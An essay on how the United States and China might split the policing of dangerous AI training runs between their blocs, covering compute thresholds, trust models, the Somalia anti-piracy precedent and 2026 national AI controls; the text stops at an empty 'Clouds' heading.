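# Dividing AI enforcement between US and Chinese spheres

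## What would be policed, and the two ways rivals could share the work

Under divided enforcement, two rival powers, the United States and China, would agree on limits to the development of artificial intelligence (AI), and each would enforce those limits only inside its own bloc. The two countries are home to most of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Both governments might come to believe that some AI projects are too dangerous for anyone to pursue, because the finished system could help a small group make a biological weapon, or because its makers could lose control of it. An agreement between them would bind only the two governments, so someone would have to stop a company in a third country, another government or a rich private group from carrying on with the same work.

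In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guessed that if the United States and China made a pact but nobody policed the rest of the world, the next developer would catch up in a couple of years. If the United States paused alone, they thought the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Both figures are rough, and nobody knows how far the best systems of 2025 were from a catastrophic one. Still, third parties matter because they could catch up while the two countries held back. A third party here is any state, firm or group, other than the two governments themselves, that could build dangerous AI.

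The alternative to dividing the work is joint enforcement, in which the rivals inspect, sanction or disrupt third-party projects together. This would be hard for two governments whose intelligence services spend much of their time targeting each other, and that difficulty is the main reason to consider a division. No published proposal sets out divided enforcement for AI in full, so any assessment has to draw on related designs, above all the one by Scher and colleagues, and on how rival powers have behaved in other fields.

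### Developers, clouds and chips

A state can take hold of an AI project at three places: the developer, the cloud provider and the chips.

Developers are the companies and laboratories that train AI models. A government can license them, audit them, fine them or arrest their managers if its courts can reach the people or the assets. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide can contribute to the most advanced research. They think this is few enough for interviews, whistleblower schemes and ordinary intelligence work to give a fair idea of what those people are doing. Developers also matter because they find ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. The draft treaty cites a trend in which the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer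 would need about one twenty-seventh of the computing power after three years, so if a state monitored only the hardware, its controls would weaken quite quickly.

Cloud providers rent out computing power by the hour from large data centres, so a developer with no chips of its own can train a large model on theirs. The provider often does not know what a customer is computing, but it knows who is paying, how many chips the customer is using and for how long, and it can cut the customer off at once. The cloud is therefore a useful place to intervene. It is awkward to assign to either power, though, because the customer, the machines and the provider's head office may be in three different countries.

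Most of the draft treaty's verification relies on chips, because they are specialised and expensive, a leading model requires thousands of them, and only a few firms can make them. They also use a lot of electricity, which helps intelligence agencies find undeclared data centres. The supply chain has chokepoints well before the finished chip. For instance, chip factories depend on advanced lithography, a field in which the Dutch company ASML excels. A power that controls a chokepoint can deny hardware to projects outside its legal jurisdiction.

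None of this helps much with an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once the file is public, no state can recall it, and training an existing model further costs far less than building a new one. Scher and colleagues propose a lower limit on such further training. They concede that if someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run, states would have to control running models as well as training them, which would be more invasive.

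### Acting alone, dividing the work, acting together

A company in a country friendly to China might buy 2,000 AI chips through dealers, install them in a warehouse with a good power connection, and begin a training run larger than either Washington or Beijing considers safe.

With no arrangement in place, each power acts as it sees fit. Washington might sanction the company or sabotage the data centre, and Beijing might treat this as an attack on a partner, even though it also wanted the project gone. Or Washington might hold back for fear of that reaction, while Beijing waits to see whether the Americans will take on the trouble and the blame, and the training run finishes in the meantime.

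Under divided enforcement, China is responsible for dealing with the company. Chinese officials press the host government, the dealers and the company until the run stops. American officials may pass on what they know but otherwise do not intervene. If the warehouse were in a country close to the United States, the roles would be reversed. Each power thus has a sphere, the set of states, firms and hardware for which it is responsible, and promises to police its own sphere and not to intervene in the other's.

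Under joint enforcement, Chinese and American officials would review the same evidence together, agree that the training run had to stop, perhaps send a mixed team of inspectors, and impose the same sanctions if the company refused access.

Hedley Bull, a theorist of international relations, drew much the same lines in *The Anarchical Society* (1977), a study of how order survives among states with no government above them. He argued that great powers use their superior strength to manage other states in several ways. They may act alone where they are locally dominant, agree to respect one another's spheres of influence, or act together as a concert or a condominium. A concert, named after the nineteenth-century Concert of Europe, is a standing practice of consulting and acting together. A condominium goes further and sets up a joint government over others. Britain and France ran one in the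 New Hebrides, in the South Pacific, from 1906 to 1980, and kept two separate police forces there throughout.

Divided enforcement is a form of Bull's spheres of influence, but it would also oblige each power to police its own friends for the other's benefit. Earlier spheres mostly gave each power permission to act within its own sphere. When Britain and Russia divided Persia into zones in 1907, they agreed not to seek concessions in each other's zones, but neither had to keep order in its own zone on the other's behalf. A division of AI enforcement that required only such restraint would be worth little.

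Even if they divided the work, the two governments would still have to negotiate which projects are forbidden and which government is responsible for whom. Once they had settled both, they could operate separately.

### A design that leans towards joint enforcement

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement is the fullest published account of how the United States and China might stop everyone, including themselves, from building artificial superintelligence. They define this as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors cannot measure that ability in advance, so the working rules concern computing power, which they can measure.

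The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single elementary calculation on a chip. The draft sorts training runs by the total number of operations they consume:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs the coalition's approval and must accept monitoring.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train freely.

For further training of models that already exist, the ban starts lower, at 10^23 operations. These limits are strict enough that they would have made it illegal to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. Under the draft, if a developer breaks the limits without permission, the coalition assumes that the aim was superintelligence and does not have to prove intent.

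Under a second rule, any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (AI chips from the American company Nvidia) may operate only in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs at most about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the draft uses. Running at half that speed, sixteen would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations but only about two weeks to reach 10^22. The rule would therefore seriously hinder a forbidden run but do little to prevent an unapproved medium-sized one.

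If its chips were H100s, the company with 2,000 chips would cross the upper line in about twelve days. At the same price per chip, its hardware would have cost a little over $60 million, which a great many firms and nearly every government could afford. Twelve days would give two foreign ministries little time to work out which of them should intervene.

The scheme centres on an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The Council approves challenge inspections (inspections of a suspect site at another party's request), sets policy and appoints the head of a technical body, which would track chips and oversee research controls. It can take positive decisions only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body. In an emergency the head of that body may tighten the limits alone, but only for thirty days. This makes the design joint in Bull's sense,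 close to a concert with a secretariat. But either country could block an inspection of a friendly country's data centre, so joint enforcement would still leave room for favouritism.

Members of the agreement would increase pressure on states outside it in steps. They would first cut off access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If a project went ahead anyway, they would turn to diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, they could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, a phrase broad enough to cover sabotage and perhaps force.

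Much of the work would still fall to each state at home. Under the first article, every party "prohibits and prevents" dangerous development within its own borders and jurisdiction. National police and intelligence agencies would do most of the searching for existing chips, and restrictions on research would take effect through domestic law. As the authors explain it, the same article also requires each party to assist "or not impede" reasonable measures against outsiders. China could therefore comply by merely standing aside while the United States dealt with an outsider.

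The draft already contains most of what a divided arrangement would need. One could keep the common limits, the domestic duties and the promise not to interfere, and drop the shared inspections and the shared decisions about whom to punish. Scher and colleagues do not propose this because they expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips, and the shared parts are meant to address that suspicion. They also wrote that the political will for their agreement did not exist.

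### The two blocs at the end of 2026

Dividing AI enforcement requires a US sphere and a Chinese sphere. So far there are only two groups, one centered on each country, and neither was formed to police AI.

The American one is Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to semiconductors and data centres. According to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF, seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories. A separate AI Opportunity Statement, about access to AI and its adoption, had 35. Much of Pax Silica's growth came in June, when the European Union and several European and Latin American states signed. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica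 declaration* (2026) gives the aims as resilient silicon supply chains and better coordination among trusted partners. The Commission confirmed that the text is not legally binding, according to Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper Global Times.

Part of this group went further on 15 November 2026, when the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), citing the State Department's release, reports that the signatories undertake to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technology includes software, materials and know-how as well as goods, while critical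 infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications. Five working groups will cover policies that favour innovation, the adoption of AI across the economy, supply chains, secure hubs for those supply chains, and security and resilience.

The declaration uses "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, but a footnote explains that for some participants this simply means artificial intelligence, according to Guancha's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news site's report that draws on the Financial Times and Euronews. The declaration is not a pact about superintelligent machines, though readers of Scher and colleagues might take it for one. The report adds that the signatories have no common list of controlled technologies and no binding joint regime for exports to China. Some EU governments found even the general definitions too broad, and feared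 that Washington would use them to press new restrictions on its allies. American officials expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign within days. It is less clear whether they did, since on 25 November Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still counted the United States and nine others.

In the one passage that comes near to enforcement, the signatories call for stronger enforcement of national policies that shield sensitive technology from "undue access, influence or control". A power would need such policies, including export controls and investment screening, to police chips within its sphere. But they are meant to keep the technology from hostile outsiders, so a signatory could honour every line and still host a training run a hundred times over the limit that Scher and colleagues propose.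 Chinese commentary treats the whole enterprise as an attack. Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper, described it as an exclusive small circle and a blockade of the AI supply chain. For the United States to police chip flows on behalf of both powers, Beijing would have to come to see some of these same controls as useful to China.

China's club is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement there on 16 July 2026, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC, a European standardisation project in China, lists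 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. By a Chinese estimate, they cover nearly half of the world's population and territory. On 9 November the foreign ministry put the number at 38, all of which it now calls founding members, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Some states, including Kazakhstan, have signed up to both clubs.

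On paper, this body is more solid than Pax Silica because it rests on a treaty. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), making China the first signatory to do so. The treaty takes effect after three ratifications. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who reviewed the text article by article, finds that it provides for a Council of all members, a Secretariat, and a right to leave with a year's notice. If the Council can't reach consensus, it decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting, so China could in principle be outvoted in its own organisation.

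The members have agreed to fairly modest joint work. They will match suppliers of AI with countries that want it, train officials, align standards, support open-source development and cooperate with the United Nations. Addressing AI risks collectively is among the stated purposes, but the functions that Magliveras lists include no power to inspect a data centre and no duty to close one. The agreement also covers only civilian AI, which leaves out the military programmes that a rival would worry about most. Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks the organization looks mostly like a framework for things China was already doing with these countries one by one. In the same collection, the economist Alicia García Herrero describes a Chinese strategy of making open-weight models the global default.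 If she is right, China's influence over its partners will grow through the kind of AI that is hardest to police once released.

Neither bloc obliges its leader to police dangerous AI projects, whether at home or among its partners, and the AI talks between Washington and Beijing in 2026 have not produced a published duty to do so either. The closest commitments are in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which nine governments, including France, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, signed with nine companies on 9 November. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed it. Japan and the United Kingdom also signed the San Francisco Declaration six days later. The developers who signed the Paris Declaration, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promise to maintain the means to shut down models within their control, even during training, and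 to comply with safety standards under the oversight of national authorities.

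## Which kinds of trust a division removes and which it leaves

If the United States and China accepted a duty to stop dangerous AI projects abroad, they would then have to decide how closely to work together. Under joint enforcement, they would have to share intelligence, admit each other's inspectors, put some of their people under shared command and agree on when to use force. Each of these exposes a government to a different kind of betrayal, and dividing enforcement between them removes some of these risks more completely than others.

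### Intelligence, inspectors, command and force

A division reduces the need to share intelligence but does not end it. Suppose an informant among the dealers tells American agencies about the warehouse with 2,000 chips. To persuade Chinese officials to join a raid, the agencies would have to show evidence, and good evidence tends to reveal its source. Beijing could then shut down the source, which might also have been reporting on Chinese companies. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this a disclosure dilemma, in which a state that reveals its proof of cheating may lose the means of catching the next cheat. Under a division, the Americans could pass on only an address and a date. That would be enough if Chinese officials went to look, found the chips and acted. If they reported an empty warehouse, Washington would again have to choose between revealing more and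 letting the matter drop.

Dividing enforcement removes the need to admit the rival's inspectors, since neither country's inspectors would enter data centres in the other's sphere. As Coe and Vaynman point out, inspectors may include spies, who can recruit sources, pick out targets for a strike or help to organise a coup. In an AI data centre, they might also learn how a company trains its models or copy the parameters of a finished one.

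A division also removes shared command, because each side's personnel report to their own government. A mixed team in the field needs a commander, and half of its members would take orders from a foreign officer whose government might be their next opponent.

A division removes only some of the trust needed to use force. To use it jointly, the two governments would have to agree that a project was dangerous enough to justify it and that milder measures had failed, and settle who would take the blame if people died. Either could stall until the training run had finished. Under a division, each would decide alone within its own sphere. But if Chinese special forces entered a partner country, American officials would still have to trust that the target was a data centre.

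Most of the trust that remains concerns what each power does out of the other's sight. Each government must believe that its rival is willing and able to act against projects in the rival's sphere. Beijing might want a training run stopped, but the host government might ignore it. Each must also believe that the rival will not use its policing role to shelter a project. A power could announce that it had closed a laboratory but leave it running. It could also close the laboratory and give the chips, staff and half-trained model to one of its own. Without its own people on site, the other power might be unable to tell these cases apart.

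Relations in 2026 gave little reason for confidence on either point. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Beijing called the charge groundless. An American official who believes the charge will not readily expect Beijing to close a Chinese company's project on request.

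Twelve days later the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a system would require the two sides only to admit that they share vulnerabilities, not to establish strategic trust first. That seems right for a warning, which puts little burden on the receiver and can be checked. Divided enforcement requires more, because the receiver must also act on the warning, perhaps against a friend. Even a warning has to reach someone, and in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

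### When inspection reveals too much

A design that gives up inspections needs some defence, because inspections seem the obvious way to reduce suspicion. Coe and Vaynman, two American political scientists, provide one in explaining why states so seldom agree to limit their arms, even though arming is so expensive. They argue that states often refuse inspections because an inspector who confirms that a military base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack the base. They find the usual explanation, that each state fears secret cheating by the other, incomplete because a state could always dispel that fear by letting the other side inspect.

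In their model, state B can arm and state A wants to be sure that it does not. In each period B may pay a cost k for a chance λ of acquiring the weapon. If the attempt succeeds, A finds out at once. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ. A rewards B for holding back and withdraws the reward on discovering an attempt. Secret arming is not worth B's while as long as

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

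S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, so it is the most A can offer. W is what B could expect from a conflict once it had the weapon, V is what B would get if the deal collapsed, and δ discounts results that arrive a period later. The left side is the reward B stands to lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the expected gain from arming in secret. Better monitoring raises τ and therefore the left side. B has no reason to cheat once monitoring reaches a minimum level, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

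When A inspects B, it also learns things that would help it in a war. Beyond some level of openness, A would do better to break the deal and exploit what it knows. This upper limit is the security requirement. Without it, the two states could always find a deal, however tempting the weapon, because B could allow as much inspection as A needed. In a hypothetical case where A needs an 80 per cent chance of detecting an attempt, and anything above 60 per cent leaves B dangerously exposed, no inspection scheme will satisfy both.

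Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the results to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed weaknesses in its forces. The most successful limits of that period covered the building of capital ships, the largest warships, which foreign spies could count without permission. Most Cold War agreements also covered arms that each superpower could monitor for itself.

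Some earlier scholars blamed domestic politics for most of these failures. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block a deal only because governments refuse the inspections that would satisfy those hawks. Their argument is persuasive for Iraq, where the fear was specific and well founded. Other cases are harder to judge, because a government that dislikes a limit for other reasons can always object to the inspectors.

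How serious this problem is for AI depends on what inspectors would need to see and what else is in the building. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons, because warships are large and look unlike anything civilian. They also expect a ban on making fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, to need less intrusive checks than a ban on turning it into bombs. The plants that make the material are few, large and slow, whereas a state could quickly turn it into bombs at any of its many military bases.

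A big data centre is easy to notice from the outside because it takes up space and draws a great deal of power. Its use is harder to verify, as with a cyber weapon, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer a bank's customers. An inspector may have to examine the computation itself to tell which, and this could expose the company's methods and its customers' data, which are on the same machines. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a general difficulty with such technology, which is that states would like to restrain the military uses without losing the civilian ones.

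In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more hopeful. They argue that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the rest of the economy, and that verification has worked before under these conditions. A giant state programme may well meet them, but the argument is much less convincing for the smaller training runs that Scher and colleagues would ban, which a company could carry out on 2,000 chips in an ordinary warehouse.

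Coe and Vaynman distinguish an open deal, in which the monitored state cooperates with the monitoring, from a closed deal, in which each side relies on its own spies, intercepts and satellites. Divided enforcement is a closed deal. Neither power has to expose itself, so the security requirement is fairly easy to meet, but each must now meet the transparency requirement without the other's help. A division is therefore best suited to projects that intelligence agencies can recognise from outside. For other projects, the two governments would be agreeing to know less in exchange for less spying.

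### The trust threshold

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out how much trust is enough for cooperation. He defines trust as a belief that the other side is "willing to reciprocate cooperation" (quoted in E-International Relations, *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?*). This belief can be more or less firm, so there must be a minimum level at which a government that sincerely wants to cooperate should take the risk. For enforcement, the trust threshold is how likely the rival must be to honor an arrangement for joining it to be better than having none.

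Call that probability p. If the rival is faithful, the government gains G compared with having no arrangement, and if the rival is not, it loses L. On average, joining brings

pG − (1 − p)L

which is more than zero when p exceeds L/(G + L).

In an invented example, joint enforcement brings a gain of 10 if the partner acts in good faith and a loss of 15 if it cheats. The loss is large because a partner that cheated would learn the other side's intelligence sources, data centre layouts and working methods. The chance of good faith must therefore be above a threshold of 15/25, or 0.60, for joint enforcement to be worthwhile. A division brings a gain of only 7, because two separate police forces would miss some projects that a combined one would stop. Its loss is 3, because neither side has exposed much and either can go back to acting alone once it notices the other cheating. The threshold for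 a division is therefore 3/10, or 0.30. A government that saw a 50% chance of good faith would expect to lose 2.5 from joint enforcement and gain 2 from a division.

With enough trust, joint enforcement becomes better than the division. Its expected value, 10p − 15(1 − p), exceeds the division's, 7p − 3(1 − p), only when p is above 0.80. When p is between 0.60 and 0.80, both arrangements are worth having, but the division is worth more.

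These results depend on the loss of 3, which assumes that the other side notices cheating in time. Suppose a power is lenient with a project in its own sphere. If the other side notices, the loss is still 3, but if it doesn't, the project runs to completion and the loss is 18. If the other side misses one such lapse in three, the average loss rises to 8 and the threshold to 0.53. If it misses half, the average loss is 10.5 and the threshold is 0.60, the same as for joint enforcement.

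| Arrangement | Gain | Average loss | Trust threshold | Joint enforcement is better when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 10 | 15 | 0.60 | – |
| Divided, every lapse spotted | 7 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Divided, one lapse in three missed | 7 | 8 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Divided, half of lapses missed | 7 | 10.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In the last row, dividing the work is not the best option at any level of trust. A government should join neither arrangement when trust is below 0.60, and should prefer the joint one when it is above 0.60.

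The table probably overstates the division's value, because it uses the same p throughout. A rival that would behave well with foreign officials present might not do so alone. If p is 0.65 with witnesses and 0.50 without them, joint enforcement is worth 1.25. The division is worth 2 if every lapse is detected, but -0.5 if one in three is not, which is worse than having no arrangement. Each government also has to clear the threshold by its own estimates. A state with more to hide would lose more by admitting inspectors, so it might favour a division at levels of trust where its rival preferred joint enforcement.

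The calculation also assumes that each power prefers to keep the agreement as long as the other does. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so no value of p would make keeping the agreement the better choice. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because even the winner would risk a war, the loss of control over its own system and a dangerous concentration of power at home. Their argument is weaker for projects in third countries, because a government could agree that superintelligence is too dangerous for anyone and still find a friendly state's smaller project useful.

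### Separate patrols off Somalia

The United States and China have policed the same third party, pirates off Somalia, side by side. From 2008, navies from dozens of countries went there to protect merchant ships. China's first task force, two destroyers and a supply ship, arrived on 6 January 2009 (Kamerling and van der Putten, 2011, *An Overseas Naval Presence without Overseas Bases*). Over six years, Chinese crews served alongside more than forty other navies (Erickson and Strange, 2015, *Chinese Cooperation to Protect Sea-Lane Security*).

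The Western navies worked mainly in three coalitions, run by the European Union, NATO and the US-led Combined Maritime Forces. They patrolled a recommended corridor through the Gulf of Aden, which the International Maritime Organization endorsed in July 2009, according to EU NAVFOR, the EU's naval force. China, Russia, India and Japan ran their own convoys instead. A leaked cable from US Embassy Beijing (2009) records a Chinese official telling American diplomats of "orders from the highest levels" to keep sole control of China's operations and avoid a "military hierarchy". This reflected a wider suspicion among Chinese military analysts, many of whom saw a naval partnership Washington was then promoting as a way for the US to keep dominating the seas, according to a commentary from the Singapore institute RSIS (2009).

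On 19 October 2009 pirates seized the *De Xin Hai*, a Chinese coal ship with a crew of 25, more than 700 nautical miles from the Somali coast. Less than three weeks later the Chinese military invited officers from other navies to Beijing to discuss what EU NAVFOR called "clarifying areas of responsibility". A Chinese diplomat, Liu Zhenmin, then raised the idea at the UN Security Council. A leaked American cable about that meeting, in Scoop's *Unsc Lauds Counter-Piracy Cooperation*, describes the request as one for "a clear geographic delineation of responsibility". According to China Brief's *Priorities and Challenges in China’s Naval Deployment in the Horn of Africa*, Rear Admiral Yin Zhuo argued that patrols would be denser if each country looked after a particular area. He wanted the United Nations to coordinate them, since China had no formal relations with NATO. This was quite close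 to a division into spheres, except that the areas would have been open sea.

The three coalitions did not want sectors and instead offered rules for coordinating ships within the corridor, according to Bruxelles2's *China acquires the right to take the lead in anti-piracy coordination*, which reported a deep disagreement but gave no reason for the refusal. A possible reason appears in another leaked cable, US Consulate Hong Kong's *China Wants to Lead International Fight on Somali Pirates* (2009), in which Commodore Tim Lowe, the British deputy commander of the US-led coalition, complains that the navies had too few ships for such a large area and kept losing them to other missions. Several navies also had duties that would have crossed any sector boundary. The EU's ships, for instance, guarded food deliveries for the World Food Programme, and would have had to hand a cargo over to another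 navy halfway or enter that navy's sector. The pirates could also cross from one sector to the next, because they had begun to use mother ships, larger vessels that carried their skiffs far out to sea.

The coalitions also had some reason to think that the existing patrols were working. At the Security Council meeting where Liu spoke, the UN's envoy for Somalia said that fewer attacks were succeeding, according to the UN's record of the debate, *Piracy off Somali Coast Not Only Criminal, but Very Successful*. He credited both the navies and the merchant ships' own protective measures. But some of the piracy had moved elsewhere. Pirates attacked almost 150 ships off the Horn of Africa between January and mid-October 2009, many of them far outside the corridor, according to China Brief.

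The navies relied on a monthly meeting in Bahrain called Shared Awareness and Deconfliction (SHADE) instead of sectors. Each navy kept command of its own ships and told the others roughly where they would be. According to the United Nations, the navies could exchange messages in real time through a system called Mercury. Kamerling and van der Putten found that, in practice, the Chinese navy had little contact with the others beyond the internet and bridge-to-bridge radio calls. Even with this limited contact, China reported by November 2009 that it had assisted 1,110 merchant ships.

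Even this light arrangement caused quarrels over rank. Bruxelles2 described a compromise in early 2010 that kept areas of responsibility alongside coordination in the corridor and gave China a turn at leading SHADE. Kamerling and van der Putten write that China had still not taken the chair by mid-2010, reportedly because India objected. China had also suggested putting every ship under UN command, but no other significant participant would accept that.

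The anti-piracy patrols support part of the case for a division. Rivals who would not serve under one command could still work against the same pirates, without putting inspectors aboard each other's ships or deciding together when to shoot. Chinese commanders followed their own rules, and one Chinese military official said that using force raised "political questions" that commanders did not settle alone, as China Brief reports. The patrols offer less support for drawing boundaries, since the other navies refused to divide the sea when China asked them to.

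They are weak evidence about good faith, because the pirates threatened every navy's merchant ships and were useful to none of them. No government had a reason to shelter pirates, so European officers did not have to worry that a Chinese frigate would deliberately let a crew go. An AI project can endanger everyone and still be valuable to the government that is supposed to shut it down. Failures at sea were also impossible to hide for long, because a hijacked ship did not arrive in port and its owner received a ransom demand. A government that let a training run finish could hide it for months.

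## How each power would police developers, clouds and chips in its own bloc

Off Somalia, China wanted each navy to look after its own area of sea. That would at least have been simple to apply, since a ship is in one place at a time. AI projects are harder to divide this way because a single project can span several countries. For example, a company could have its head office in Singapore, its parent company in Shenzhen and its engineers in London. The engineers could rent machines in Indonesia from an American cloud provider, using chips that Nvidia designed in California and TSMC made in Taiwan.

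This example places Singapore, Britain and Taiwan in the American sphere and Indonesia in the Chinese one. If the company starts a forbidden training run, which power must act depends on which fact determines jurisdiction.

| Layer | Responsibility follows | In this example | Responsible power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Headquarters | Singapore | United States |
| Developer | Place of work | London | United States |
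| Developer | Ownership | Shenzhen | China |
| Cloud | Operator | American company | United States |
| Cloud | Data centre | Indonesia | China |
| Cloud | Customer | Singapore company, Chinese parent | Either, depending on whether the parent counts |
| Chips | Designer | Nvidia | United States |
| Chips | Manufacturer | TSMC | United States |
| Chips | Present location | Indonesia | China |

These rules are a reconstruction. The two governments already use several of them in their export laws, but to decide whom to restrict rather than who has to police whom.

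### Developers

A company's headquarters is easy to look up, and its managers and bank accounts are often nearby. But a company can move its headquarters on paper in a few weeks. Ownership is harder to disguise for long, but tracing it takes investigators, and some AI companies have investors from both blocs. The place of work is the strongest candidate for the main rule for assigning companies to a bloc, because the government there can send police to the office the same day. Ownership would then be a fallback for subsidiaries that a parent sets up abroad to escape the rules at home.

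Both governments already consider ownership. American chip controls cover companies headquartered in China and those whose ultimate parent is there. China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), now requires exporters to register before a foreign owner takes control of certain AI technologies developed in China. A Chinese laboratory with such technology therefore can't leave the Chinese sphere through a sale without the government knowing.

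The Trump administration's way of talking about AI implies a much looser rule. Werbach (2025) writes in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that officials now think of "American AI" as whatever runs on chips and models that the United States controls, whereas they once meant the AI of allies who had accepted certain commitments. The new definition may be sensible for counting sales, but it would not work for dividing enforcement, because it would make Washington responsible for any Chinese company with a room full of Nvidia chips.

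The United States has no law under which an agency licenses AI models, but in 2026 the government came close to licensing them. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model strikingly good at finding and exploiting software flaws. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409. The order sets up classified tests of a model's hacking ability, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for access for up to 30 days before the model goes to selected partners.

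The order is voluntary and expressly denies creating a licensing requirement. A commentary in Just Security points out that the president would have needed a statute to create one, and the order does not invoke any. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export control law instead. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the department suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it could comply only by switching the models off for every customer, and they stayed off until the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

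On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and waited until July for approval to release it generally. The Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes this sequence and argues that the steps together amount to licensing. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but its description seems fair, because a company that has watched the government take a competitor's product off the market will not treat the next request as optional. The article also mentions two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to give such powers a legal basis.

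Washington can therefore act against an American developer very quickly, but a developer that went to court might win. Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but had still not published it on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the United States could end up asking an ally to suppress a kind of model that the ally's own experts have never been allowed to test.

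China's system is older and more orderly. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Werbach describes these assessments, which the Cyberspace Administration of China oversees, as a form of licensing for chatbots. They deal mostly with content. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, thinks China could easily adapt them to restrict models on safety grounds. He is probably right about the process, since the officials are in post and companies are used to submitting their models. But China would need to replace the tests themselves, because a model that avoids forbidden political topics may still be able to help design a pathogen. China has no general AI law to cover such risks, though scholars put forward a draft in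 early 2025 to test opinion.

Beijing has also begun to control AI exports. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. The proposal would ban the export of software that uses AI to write and mutate malicious code, and require a licence to export AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities. In published answers to the press, the ministry's spokesperson said that such technology could endanger everyone if non-state actors obtained it, and that AI must stay under human control. Much the same fear prompted the American order in June. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, Chinese officials had also discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign access to the companies' most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

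Almost all of both governments' tools apply when a developer releases or exports a model. The Chinese filing rules exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, and the American framework applies once a model is finished. An agreement against dangerous training runs would require both governments to step in months earlier, when there is no product to withhold and perhaps nothing to test, and neither has a published power designed for intervening at that stage.

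### Clouds

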